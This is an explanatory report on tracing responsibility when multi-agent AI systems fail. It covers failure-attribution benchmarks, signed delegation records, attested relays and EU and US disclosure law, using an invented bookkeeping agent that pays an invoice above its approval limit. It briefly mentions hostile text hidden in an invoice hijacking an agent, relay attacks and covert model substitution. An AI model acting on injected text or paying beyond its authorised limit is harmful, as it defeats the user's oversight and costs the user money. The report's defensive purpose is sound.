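If people struggle to find the error, a program might find it for them. Automated failure attribution takes the trace of a failed task and identifies the decisive step and the agent responsible. A step is usually considered decisive if the task would succeed after replacing that step's action with a correct one and rerunning the rest of the task from there. If several steps meet this condition, the earliest one counts as decisive, and the agent that performed it is the responsible agent.

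Researchers score such programs against the verdicts of human annotators. For *N* failed traces, with *a*ⱼ and *t*ⱼ as the annotators' choice of agent and step and *â*ⱼ and *t̂*ⱼ as the program's,

agent accuracy = (1/*N*) Σⱼ 1[*â*ⱼ = *a*ⱼ]

step accuracy = (1/*N*) Σⱼ 1[*t̂*ⱼ = *t*ⱼ]

Finding the step where an error occurred is much harder than finding the agent responsible. In a trace with four agents and 50 steps, a random guess would be right about the agent 25 per cent of the time and about the step 2 per cent of the time.

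Zhang, Yin and colleagues introduced the benchmark Who&When in 2025, with failures from 127 multi-agent systems. They tested three ways of using a language model to find the error: reading the whole trace at once, going through it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly choosing which half of the remaining trace contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5 per cent for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2 per cent for identifying the step where the error occurred. Zhao and colleagues cite a similar result from TRAIL, another 2025 benchmark, in which leading models located only a small fraction of the errors in raw traces. Current models may do considerably better on both benchmarks.

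A program can find errors more easily if it has a list of what a successful result must contain. AgentGUI includes an automated manager, a language model that breaks a task into criteria and looks for evidence that the agent has met each one. In a test, agents had to produce 15 files from a synthetic patient record. After one audit, the completion rate rose from 44 to 78 per cent for one small model and from 92 to 98 per cent for a larger one. The scoring program checked only that the files existed, so the experiment doesn't show that the manager could distinguish good content from bad.

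For the invoice, a similar check would test whether every payment above 5,000 euros has a recorded approval. It could show that the approval was missing without identifying which agent was at fault.

### Two agents, each a necessary cause

The definition of a decisive step assumes that one answer is best, but this invented trace has two good answers. The order was for 5,900 euros, including delivery, and the invoice was for 6,200.

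| Step | Agent | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Orchestrator | Reads the request, including the 5,000-euro limit |
| 2 | Orchestrator | Writes a brief that leaves out the limit |
| 3 | Subagent | Retrieves the invoice and the order |
| 4 | Subagent | Attributes the difference of 300 euros to delivery and accepts the match |
| 5 | Subagent | Pays 6,200 euros |

If the orchestrator had included the limit at step 2, the subagent would have asked the office manager before paying. If the subagent had rejected the match at step 4, it would not have paid either. The unapproved payment required both mistakes. Under the earliest-step rule, the correct answer is the orchestrator at step 2. A program that named the subagent and step 4 would score zero on both measures, even though it had found a real fault that the company should fix.

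The paper on MP-Bench, a 2026 benchmark, argues that many failures have several defensible causes, and that scores are low partly because some benchmarks accept only one.

If every failure had two defensible causes, a program that always named one of them but couldn't tell which the annotator had chosen would be marked right half the time. A program that scored 53.5 per cent on agents could therefore, in principle, be performing quite well. But for the same program to score only 14.2 per cent on steps, an average failure would need about seven defensible steps. That seems too many, so the programs of 2025 probably did miss a good number of real causes.

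There are also reasons to keep the single label. A program told to name the earliest decisive step should be able to do so, and a developer needs to know where to start. Accepting several answers can make a benchmark too easy, because a program that lists every step in the trace will always include the right one. The scoring therefore has to penalise wrongly flagged steps as well as missed ones.

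The counterfactual test can also fail to find any cause. Suppose the brief had omitted the limit and the deployer's system prompt had also told the subagent to pay known suppliers without asking. Correcting either error alone would not have stopped the payment, so neither step is decisive, although both contributed.

Replaying the task tests the cause of an error more directly than asking a model to identify it. Zhao and colleagues mention AGDebugger, a tool that lets developers edit the messages between agents and reset a run. Because models don't always respond the same way, the accounting-software company could run the task 20 times with the original brief and 20 times with the limit added, using a simulated bank connection. If the subagent paid without approval in 18 of the original runs and 2 of the corrected ones, the brief's causal contribution, as Hu and colleagues define it, would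 be 0.8. Correcting the subagent's comparison instead might also give 0.8. The two contributions would add up to 1.6, so they couldn't be percentages of the blame, and the company would still have to decide how to divide the cost.

### What to put in front of the office manager

The experiments give more support to a short list of consequential decisions than to a bare summary or a full trace. For this payment, the list could state that the order was for 5,900 euros, that the agent treated the other 300 as delivery charges, and that it paid without asking for approval. Each line should link to the document or log entry behind it. She could read the list in under a minute, and any of the three lines might make her question the payment.

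The software should take these facts from the invoice, the order and the payment log wherever it can. A list based on the agent's own account may repeat the agent's mistake, as the researchers' green ticks could in the Magentic-UI study. The list should appear before the payment, and only for decisions that affect the amount, the recipient or a condition she has set. If it appeared for every decision, she would have to check every invoice, including the many that are in order.

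Developers still need the full trace, including the brief, to repair the system. An attribution program could give them a few steps to examine first, but the 2025 results suggest it would be too unreliable to settle which company should pay for the mistake.

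## Signed records of who delegated what

Suppose the bookkeeping agent passed the payment to a payment company's agent, and the two companies now disagree about who released 6,200 euros without approval. Each will rely on its own log, which it could have edited since. Digital signatures make such edits detectable and can also provide evidence of who authorised the payment, which was the office manager's fifth question.

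These signatures depend on hashes. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, which is 256 bits long in the common SHA-256. The same text always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. To sign a text, a company combines the text's hash with a private key that only the company has. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that text.

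### How agents receive permission today

Most software passes on permission with tokens. Under OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard, a person can give a program limited access to an account without sharing a password. An authorisation server issues an access token, and the program presents it with each request. One token might let an agent read invoices and another let it pay them.

*RFC 8693*, a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes how a program can exchange one token for another, for either impersonation or delegation. If the bookkeeping agent impersonates the office manager, its token identifies only her, and the bank can't tell the two apart. With delegation, the token identifies both. An "act" (actor) claim names the party acting for her, and one act claim can contain another. A token for the invoice could list the office manager as the subject, the payment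 subagent as the current actor and, nested inside that entry, the orchestrator as an earlier actor.

However, the nested names are weak evidence. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2026) that earlier actors "remain informational only", and that the standard doesn't define how to preserve or validate the path from one exchange to the next. If a server left the orchestrator out of a new token, the bank would have no standard way to detect the omission.

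A program can also exchange its token for one with fewer permissions. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the office manager may take, and *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the sets that the orchestrator and the subagent receive, then every exchange should keep to

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

A user might be allowed to pay any supplier up to 20,000 euros, while her orchestrator may pay only one supplier up to 5,000 and the subagent that checks the order may only read documents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *AI Identity* why this narrowing is hard to enforce across companies. No widely deployed token format contains a verifiable delegation chain, and companies have no shared vocabulary for comparing permissions. If one company calls a permission "payments:write" and another calls it "transfers", software can't tell which is narrower.

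Many companies have yet to give agents their own identities, let alone narrow each agent's authority. Otsuka and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 45.6 per cent of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, and only 21.9 per cent treated agents as having their own identities. If ten agents use the same key, nobody can tell from the key which of them made a payment.

### Why a valid token is not a receipt

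An authorisation server issues a token before the agent acts, so the token can't record what the agent then did. Suppose the payment subagent has a token for supplier payments up to 10,000 euros. The token is equally valid whether the subagent pays the correct 5,900 euros, pays 6,200, or obeys text that a fraudster hid in the invoice. Otsuka and colleagues stress that when hostile text takes over an agent mid-task, its credentials still pass every check.

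Anyone who copies an ordinary token can use it. With a newer method called DPoP, the agent must also sign each request with a private key, so a copied token is useless without the key. This gives better evidence of which program sent a request, but it does not record what the program wrote or whether the company that delegated the work knew about it.

### Signing the output and the link

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) proposes a record meant to show, after something has gone wrong, which company released the exact text in question and whether the company above it in the chain authorised the link. When the payment company's agent finishes its work, the method works as follows.

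1. The payment company's runtime, the program that runs the agent, computes a hash of the output.
2. The runtime puts the hash in a record, along with the company's name, the time, an expiry date, a reference to the record of the company that delegated the task, the number of links so far and a random number for one-time use.
3. Both companies sign a description of the link between them.
4. The runtime signs the completed record and sends it with the output.
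5. The recipient's software looks up the public keys, checks the signatures and the expiry date, and computes the hash again from the text it received. It rejects a record whose random number it has seen before, since someone may be replaying an old one.

The language model cannot access the private key and does not fill in any signed fields, so hostile text in an invoice could change the model's output but not the company named in the record.

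Liu and Yu call the delegating company the parent and the other company the child. If *P* is the parent's record and *C* is the child's record before anyone has signed it, both companies sign

τ = (label, H(*P*), *C*)

where H is the hash function and the label identifies the text as a description of a link, so that nobody can reuse the signature for another purpose. Changing any field in either record changes τ, and the signatures no longer match.

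This could settle an argument about what the brief said. If the accounting-software company's runtime treats the brief to the payment company as an output, *P* contains its hash. If the accounting-software company later produces the brief, anyone can check that it is the text the payment company's record is linked to. If the 5,000-euro limit is in it, the payment company can't claim that the limit was missing. But the accounting-software company must have kept a readable copy, because nobody can recover a text from its hash. If it had only ciphertext, like users of Codex with encrypted briefs, the hash would show only that the ciphertext had not changed.

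*C* includes the hash of the child's output, so the parent can sign only once that output exists. In Liu and Yu's local test, the child's model wrote its answer before the parent signed. A payment product would need to treat the payment instruction as the output and send it to the bank only after the parent signs. Otherwise the parent might refuse to sign a payment that had already gone through.

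### Three companies and a stolen key

In a simpler design, only the child signs its record, which includes a hash of the parent's record. If someone removes or alters a record, the hash in the next one no longer matches. This check is reliable only while every private key stays secret.

Suppose the accounting-software company delegates a payment to the payment company, which delegates a currency conversion to an exchange firm. A thief steals the exchange firm's private key and uses it to sign a record of a 40,000-euro transfer to an unknown account. To divert suspicion, the thief names the accounting-software company as the parent.

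| What the recipient checks | Only the child signs | Parent and child both sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange firm's signature | Valid, because the thief has its key | Valid, because the thief has its key |
| Hash of the accounting-software company's record | Correct, because the thief has a copy of the record | Correct, because the thief has a copy of the record |
| Accounting-software company's signature on the link | Not required | Missing |
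| Result | Accepts the false parent | Rejects the record |

In the simpler design, investigators would conclude that the accounting-software company had ordered the transfer. In the co-signed design, the thief can't get around the problem by copying the company's real signature from its link to the payment company, because that signature covers a different child record. Liu and Yu also examined a version that uses a Merkle root, a hash of the whole chain so far. It fails in the same way as the simpler design because only the child signs it.

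Even with the extra signature, a thief with both companies' keys can forge the link. A thief with only the exchange firm's key can still rewrite the record of the firm's internal steps, which need no outside signature. The parent must also refuse to sign links that it did not order. If its software signs every request automatically, the thief can get a false link signed by requesting it.

Liu and Yu altered chains in 27,000 trials, using five kinds of attack, and their program rejected every altered chain. This shows that the program applies its rules to those attacks, but an attack they did not think of could still succeed.

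### What the signatures cost

The extra time is small compared with the time a model takes. In the local test, three services on one computer acted as separate companies. They found each other through Agent2Agent, called a tool and produced an answer with a small language model. Each arrangement ran 30 times.

| Arrangement | Average time per task | Size of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No signatures | 770.8 ms | 0 bytes |
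| Only the child signs | 826.2 ms | 1,868 bytes |
| Parent and child both sign | 813.1 ms | 2,096 bytes |

Co-signing added 42.3 milliseconds, or 5.5 per cent, but part of that difference is probably random variation in how long the model took to write, because the version with fewer signatures took longer. Creating and checking the co-signed record took about 28 milliseconds.

Liu and Yu also ran the two signing services and the checking program in three separate Amazon data-centre zones. Across 1,000 runs, creating the evidence for a path took 3.7 milliseconds on average, and checking it took 5.0 milliseconds. These figures leave out encrypted connections, a separate key-storage service, and the model itself. Requiring the parent to be online may be a bigger problem in practice. If the accounting-software company's signing service is down, the payment company can't complete a link, and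 the delegation fails.

### A record that starts with a person

Liu and Yu's records identify companies. The office manager's fifth question is about a person, and the Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes, starts with one. When she gives the agent a task, the issuer, for example the accounting-software company, creates a token with her identity, a description of what she authorised, an expiry time and the current session. The issuer signs all of this. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry, called a hop, with its name and a short summary of the action. The signature on hop *n* covers

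[root signature, hop 1, …, hop *n* − 1, new hop]

so changing an early hop invalidates every later signature. A recipient can check the whole token offline with the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. Dalugoda estimates that this takes less than two milliseconds for ten hops.

The task description could help preserve instructions that get lost when one agent briefs another. If the issuer copied "ask me first above 5,000 euros" into it, the payment agent would receive those words even if the orchestrator's brief left them out. However, the protocol doesn't enforce the limit, so the payment software would still have to read it and compare it with the payment amount.

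The current version, 0.1, uses the issuer's key for every hop, so, as Dalugoda acknowledges, a hop's signature shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent performed it. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version. The protocol also assumes that nobody steals the issuer's key, so it doesn't address the exchange firm's problem. The office manager doesn't sign anything herself, so if the accounting-software company put the wrong limit in the token, the token's signature would still be valid.

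### Standards in progress

Dalugoda has submitted the protocol to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit a draft there, and as of March 2026 this was an individual submission that no working group had adopted. Sweeney (2026) reports in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that several dozen individual drafts deal with some part of agent identity or delegation, and that the IETF's OAuth group added agents acting for users to its remit in June. Sweeney also notes that no standard yet defines a portable record of which agent used whose credential for which operation.

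One draft that has got further, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), describes how agents can identify themselves and obtain permission. The IETF's working group on identity for running programs adopted the draft and by September had replaced it with its own version. The July text, the IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), applies existing standards and defines no new protocol, so a company could probably adopt much of it with tools it already has. The security section was still a placeholder in an earlier version that Otsuka and colleagues reviewed in April.

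Other drafts try to fix the `act` claim. A June version by Prasad and colleagues defines six formats for a chain of actors, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new entry that lists each delegation in verifiable form.

The OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for logging in, has focused on user consent. Otsuka and colleagues describe its "on-behalf-of" method, in which a token identifies the user and the agent separately. In another OpenID method, CIBA, an agent that needs permission contacts the identity provider, which sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a token if the user approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that CIBA can keep up with agents that act all day without supervision. It seems quite practical for a bookkeeping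 agent that asks only about payments above 5,000 euros, and the token would be much better evidence of approval than a line in the trace that a model may have written.

| Work | What it could show about the invoice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues (act claim) | Which agent is acting for the office manager now | Published standard |
| CIBA | That she approved on her own device | Published standard |
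| On-behalf-of tokens for agents | The user and the agent, separately | Proposal in April 2026 |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Which agent sent the request, and for whom | Working-group draft, September 2026 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Every agent in the chain of tokens | Individual draft, June 2026 |
| Dalugoda | What she asked for, and each recorded hop | Individual draft, March 2026 |
| Liu and Yu | Which company released which text, and who agreed to the link | Research prototype |

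### Relays in attested hardware

A relay can read and change everything it forwards, and signing its output would only show that the relay had sent the altered text. In *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead split the relay in two so that its operator can't read or change the text. Login, billing and account selection stay on the operator's ordinary computer. The part that handles the text runs in an enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or modify.

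To show the customer what is running in the enclave, the hardware platform computes a hash of the whole program it loads, called a measurement, and signs a statement containing it. The statement also includes a fresh random number from the customer and a hash of the enclave's connection certificate, so the operator can't reuse an old statement or present one enclave's statement while connecting the customer to something else. A small program on the customer's side checks all this and sends a request only if every check passes.

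The measurement is useful only if the customer knows what it should be. The operator publishes the source code and records the expected measurement in a public log that nobody can change unnoticed. The customer, or someone the customer trusts, reads the code, builds the program and confirms that the measurement matches. Xie and colleagues kept the code that handles text to 851 lines so that it would be feasible to review. A review can still miss faults in code this short. When they planted ten in it, one coding agent found eight and another found all ten.

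They tested four attacks from the study of malicious relays, including altered tool calls and stolen passwords. All four worked on an ordinary relay and failed on theirs. Compared with a direct connection, their relay added 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, while an ordinary relay would have added 3.7. It added 183 milliseconds to a 4-megabyte request, such as one with images.

The operator can still see the account, the number of tokens, and the size and timing of messages. This metadata can leak content. Xie and colleagues cite research in which observers reconstructed parts of a streamed answer from the lengths of its pieces. The operator can also choose among the providers the enclave's program permits, but it can't add a new destination or change the model's name in the request.

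### Attesting the model itself

The attested relay guarantees only that it forwards the request faithfully to a host. Xie and colleagues assume that the host is honest and runs the named model. A customer who wants evidence of that needs a host that runs the model in protected hardware. Some services now offer this, but Xie and colleagues note that customers can then use only the models those services host.

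| | Attested relay | Attested model execution |
|---|---|---|
| What the hardware measures | The program that forwards text | The programs that run the model, and possibly its weights |
| Who checks it | The customer's software, before sending | The customer's software, before sending |
| What the customer must trust | The hardware maker, the reviewed code, the certificate authorities and the host | The hardware maker, a much larger set of programs, and whoever published the expected measurement |
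| What could still go wrong | The host runs another model | The right model gives a wrong answer |

The measurement must cover the weights as well as the program, because otherwise a host could load a cheaper model into approved software. For example, the measured program could hash the weights when it loads them. Quantised weights would have a different hash, so this would also reveal undisclosed rounding by the host. The developer of a closed model could publish the hash without publishing the weights. Customers would then know that the model had not changed, which statistical tests for substitution can only estimate.

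Putting a model's hash in an identity document is much weaker. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, argue that such a hash is just a label if nothing checks it while the agent runs. Someone could register an agent with one model and secretly switch to another.

Protected hardware has weaknesses too. Xie and colleagues leave out physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from a processor's timing or memory use, though they acknowledge that researchers have broken some enclaves in these ways. A customer therefore has to trust the hardware maker instead of the relay or host, which may be an improvement.

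### False statements, unknown keys and missing steps

A signature doesn't make an output true or safe. If the subagent wrongly decides that delivery charges explain the extra 300 euros, the runtime will still sign "Invoice matches, 6,200 euros paid". The office manager can prove which company released that sentence, which may help her recover the money, but she has to compare the invoice with the order to find the mistake.

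Someone must also decide whose keys to trust. Liu and Yu rely on a registry that admits only authorised companies. Without one, a fraudster could create a key, call it "Reliable Payments" and sign valid records. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker in an open system can register valid identities at almost no cost. A bank could keep a list of payment companies it has checked, but a small software firm would struggle to do the same for every tool and agent its product might use. The list also has to be kept current, so that a stolen key stops being accepted within hours. Liu and Yu's prototype can revoke a key in one checking program but has no system for notifying the others.

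Signed records don't show steps that nobody signed. If the payment company gives part of the work to a contractor and signs the result as its own, the chain looks complete to everyone else. Liu and Yu include the number of links in each record, so a recipient can tell if someone later removes a signed record, but this doesn't reveal a contractor that never had one. Their prototype also has no sequence numbers for outputs within a session, so a company could withhold one of its signed messages and the recipient might not notice.

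Most delegation steps are currently unsigned. Citing the 2025 AI Agent Index, Dalugoda reports that only one of the 30 agents it covers, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. A website can use the signature to confirm which service sent a request, but the signature doesn't show what the user asked for or which subagent prepared the request. ChatGPT Agent therefore provided only a small part of what Liu and Yu or Dalugoda propose. Other agents may have started signing since the end of 2025.

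### Software that checks for the office manager

An office manager will not compare hashes, so a program would have to do it for her. For the 6,200-euro payment, it would need to check at least the following.

| Check | What the program needs |
|---|---|
| Did the company release exactly this report? | The signed record and the original text, before the product reformats it |
| Did both companies agree to every link? | Both signatures on each link, and the full number of records |
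| Do the keys belong to the companies named? | A current registry, including revoked keys |
| Did she permit this amount? | Her signed condition, and proof of approval if the sum is above 5,000 euros |
| Did an approved relay and model handle the request? | Hardware statements and the expected measurements |
| Is any step missing? | A list of the steps that should have produced a record |

The last check is the hardest because the program could detect a gap only if it already had a list of the agents in the chain. The accounting-software company could supply that list for its own agents but not for the payment company's.

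It also matters who runs the program. The accounting-software company, the obvious candidate, would be checking its own work. The office manager's bank is better placed to check permission, because it can refuse the transfer before the money leaves the account, but it probably would not see the relay or the model. Those have to be checked where the request starts, as in Xie and colleagues' design, and an office manager who uses the product in a browser would depend on the deployer to do it. Her employer could hire an independent firm to maintain the registry and the expected measurements, though a small company may not find that worth the money.

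The program should report each check separately and mark as "unknown" anything it can't verify. A single green tick beside "Invoice matches, 6,200 euros paid" would be misleading, because the user might take it as confirmation that the invoice matched.

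## Legal and contractual duties to disclose the chain

The office manager's software can check a signature or a hardware statement only if a company supplies one. For the rest of the chain, she depends on companies to name their suppliers. The European Union's AI Act requires many disclosures, but most go to other companies or regulators.

### Roles and dates in the AI Act

In the Act, a provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The Act's "deployer" is whoever uses the system at work. The accounting-software company is therefore the provider of the bookkeeping agent, and the office manager's employer is the deployer. "Business user" is a clearer name for the employer, because the accounting-software company configures the agent and offers it to customers.

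The EU AI Act gives providers of general-purpose AI models, which include most base models, a separate role, but it gives relays and orchestrators no role of their own. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre, observes that real supply chains are often far more complex and changeable than the Act's roles imply.

Many of the duties in the EU AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement. Paying a supplier's invoice isn't a listed use, but an agent that ranks job applicants would normally be high-risk.

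The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties shortly before they were due to apply. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, and these are the resulting dates.

| Article | Who informs whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 53 | Model providers inform authorities and companies that build on the model, and publish a training summary | 2 August 2025 |
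| 50 | Providers make sure people know they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| 25(4) | Suppliers inform the provider of a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems inform business users | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Business users inform workers and people affected | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | Business users explain decisions to people affected | 2 August 2026, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |

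The earlier high-risk date is for the uses in Annex III, and the later one is for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 is outside the chapter that the Omnibus postponed, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems do not yet apply.

A high-risk system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A vendor that replaced the base model behind an existing applicant-ranking agent in 2028 might therefore have to make the agent comply, though the Omnibus does not specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

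### What a model's provider must pass on

Providers of general-purpose models have four duties under *Article 53*, as currently published on the European Commission's website. They must keep technical documentation, which authorities can request, and give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own systems. They must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

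The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information those companies should receive. It includes the model's intended tasks, release date, architecture, number of parameters and licence, along with the type and origin of its training data. The accounting-software company could use this to judge whether a model suits bookkeeping. However, the list doesn't include any earlier model that the provider used to build this one. Article 53 also doesn't require the accounting-software company to pass any of the information on to its customers.

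The duty to inform other companies does not override trade secret protection, so a provider can withhold some details. Providers of models with public weights and a free, open-source licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the Act classes the model as one with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Exempt providers must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The exemption makes some sense because outsiders can examine an open model themselves, but published weights do not reveal what data the model was trained on.

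### What suppliers and users of high-risk systems must disclose

For high-risk systems, the Act also covers the provider's suppliers. Paragraph 4 of the European Commission's *Article 25* requires the provider and any third party that supplies an AI model, tool, service or component for the system to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. The Omnibus added "AI model" to that list and made breaches of the paragraph punishable by fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

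A relay supplies a service, so the vendor of an applicant-ranking agent would probably need such an agreement with its relay. It is less clear what happens if that relay buys from a second relay unknown to the vendor. The Act gives the vendor a reason to ask about other relays, since it can't sign an agreement with a company it doesn't know about.

The vendor must then inform the employer. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to identify the provider and explain the system's purpose, tested accuracy, known risks and means of human oversight, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The instructions must also mention foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. A fallback to a weaker model might be one, so a vendor might have to disclose that the fallback exists, but it would not have to name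 the model, the relay or the subagents.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that someone can trace how they worked. It specifies minimum log contents in detail only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. For other systems, the log must cover events relevant to risk and monitoring, and the vendor has some freedom to decide which events those are. A log of tool calls without the briefs that led to them might satisfy the article.

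Under Article 26, the employer must tell its workers before it uses a high-risk system at work, and must tell applicants if the system helps to make decisions about them. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 86 entitles a rejected applicant to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. An employer that does not know which model ranked the applicants could still answer that the agent ranked them by experience and a manager rejected the lower half. According to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, the right is likely to have limited practical effect, partly because it covers only high-risk systems and partly because EU data-protection law already contains a similar one.

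Authorities can learn much more. The technical documentation for a high-risk system must describe any pre-trained models from third parties and how the provider modified them. The Omnibus lets bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, which can request it from the provider if necessary. The rejected applicant could complain to such a body, which could find out which base model had ranked the applications, though the applicant might never find out.

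### What the office manager can demand

Since her bookkeeping agent isn't high-risk, only Articles 50 and 53 are likely to help her. Article 50 requires the accounting-software company to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus gave providers of older systems until 2 December 2026 to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way. That extension doesn't cover the duty to inform people, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. She already knows her agent is an AI system, so she would learn nothing new from an Article 50 disclosure.

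None of these articles gives her a right to ask for the name of the base model, the relay or the subagents. She could still find the base model's name in a public training summary. The Commission's July 2025 template for these summaries has an entry for any earlier model that the provider modified. This would help only if the firm that made the bookkeeping fine-tune counts as a model provider, which depends on how much training it did.

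Data-protection law may help more with the relay. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask who has received their personal data. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case against the Austrian postal service, that the answer must normally identify the actual recipients if the person asks for them. If the office manager's name was in the request, she could ask whoever is responsible for the data, probably her employer, which companies had received it. The answer could include a relay or a host, but she wouldn't learn from it which model either of them ran.

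### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the AI Act explains that not every fine-tuned model counts as a new model. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models offer a rule of thumb. A company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If *B* is the compute for the original and *M* the compute for the modification, the condition is

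*M*/*B* > 1/3

A company that can't find out or estimate *B* uses a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ for original models with systemic risk.

Cursor says its own training took about three quarters of the compute for Composer 2, so *M*/*B* = 0.75/0.25 = 3, nine times the threshold. For Composer 2.5, the ratio is 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7, 17 times the threshold.

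These results are arithmetic on Cursor's own figures, not a legal finding. The guidelines have their own rules for what counts as training compute, and Cursor may have counted differently. The margin is wide, though. If *s* is the modifier's share of the total, the condition is *s*/(1 − *s*) > 1/3, or *s* > 1/4. Cursor would fall below that threshold only if it had overstated its share of Composer 2 by a factor of three.

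If Cursor is a provider, its duties still give customers limited information. A modifier's duties cover only the modification, and the duty to inform companies that build on the model does little for customers when Cursor builds the model into its own editor. The public training summary would help customers most, since the template would require Cursor to name Kimi K2.5 in it.

The rule may not help the office manager. A specialist firm that briefly trained a base model on accounting records would probably stay well below the one-third threshold, so it would owe no summary. Yet its model would be closer to the base than Composer 2 is, and more likely to have kept the base model's faults. The threshold reasonably spares small firms paperwork, but it is a poor guide to what a user might want to know about a model's origins.

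### Deception and disclosure in US law

American consumer-protection law starts from what a seller claims. The Federal Trade Commission Act and similar laws in most states prohibit deceptive practices. A relay that charges for GPT-6 Astra but secretly serves a cheaper model makes a false claim about its product, the sort of conduct these laws address.

Deception is harder to establish when a product never names its model. Regulators can treat silence as deceptive, but they would have to show that the omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decision. When Cursor credited Composer 2 to its first continued pretraining run without naming Kimi, some customers may have inferred that the whole model was Cursor's. It is debatable whether knowing about Kimi would have changed their decision to buy, though a company that avoids Chinese models for security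 reasons could make a good case that it would have.

Some state laws require disclosure directly. A California law in force since January 2026 requires developers of generative AI, including companies that substantially modify a model, to publish information about their training datasets. This could reveal something about a fine-tune. In Utah, a business using generative AI must say so if a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with AI or a person. Neither law requires a company to list the relays or subagents that handled a request.

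### What a contract can add

Customers can negotiate for contract terms that the law does not require. According to an article on agentic AI contracts on the legal website Mondaq, agent vendors often tell customers that they buy access to models on the developers' standard terms and have little power to negotiate. They say they can't predict when a developer will retune, restrict or retire a model, and that they often hear of changes when everyone else does. If they promised customers more than the developers promise them, they argue, they would have to cover the difference themselves.

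According to the article, customers have heard this argument before. Traditional outsourcing contracts could include a list of important subcontractors, advance notice of changes and a right to refuse them. The supplier was still responsible for its subcontractors' failures, because it had chosen them and charged for the combined service. When suppliers moved to cloud computing, some argued that a cloud failure was like a power cut and nobody's fault. Customers objected, and suppliers eventually dealt with the risk through backup systems, insurance and higher prices.

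A model affects an agent's decisions as well as the service's availability. Suppose an agent reviews complaints and gives customers credit. If the developer retunes the model, the agent keeps running but may give more credit than before, and redundant servers can't prevent this. A vendor therefore has good reason not to guarantee every decision. The article suggests that the vendor instead promise to follow an agreed workflow and meet measurable targets.

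The vendor has less excuse for refusing to make commitments about things it controls. According to the article, these include what the agent may do, how the vendor protects customers' data and what record the agent leaves. The accounting-software company that sells the bookkeeping agent can't promise that the model will read every invoice correctly, but it can promise that its software will block any unapproved payment above the customer's limit.

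Records are a less convincing example, because a vendor that builds on a system with encrypted briefs can't give its customer a readable copy, even if it wants to. The vendor would have to choose another supplier, or get this one to promise readable copies, before promising them to its customer.

| Contract term | What the customer could learn | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| List of subcontractors | The names of the model developer, host and relay | It may cover only major or direct suppliers |
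| Notice of model changes | When the vendor replaces or updates a model | The vendor may itself learn late, or not at all |
| Audit rights | Logs, test results and security measures | The vendor can't open another company's systems |
| Direct agreement with the model developer | Information that only the developer has | The developer may refuse to negotiate |

Notice is more useful if the customer can act on it. The Mondaq article suggests that the vendor test a replacement model first and explain the likely effects. The customer could reduce or suspend the agent's authority until it approves the change. For example, the office manager's employer might let the agent prepare payments but not release them. If the new model failed the agreed tests, the customer could leave with a refund and help moving its work elsewhere.

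These terms suit a large customer with lawyers and some bargaining power. A small firm that buys bookkeeping software usually accepts the vendor's standard terms, just as the vendor usually accepts the model developer's.

### OpenAI and Cursor

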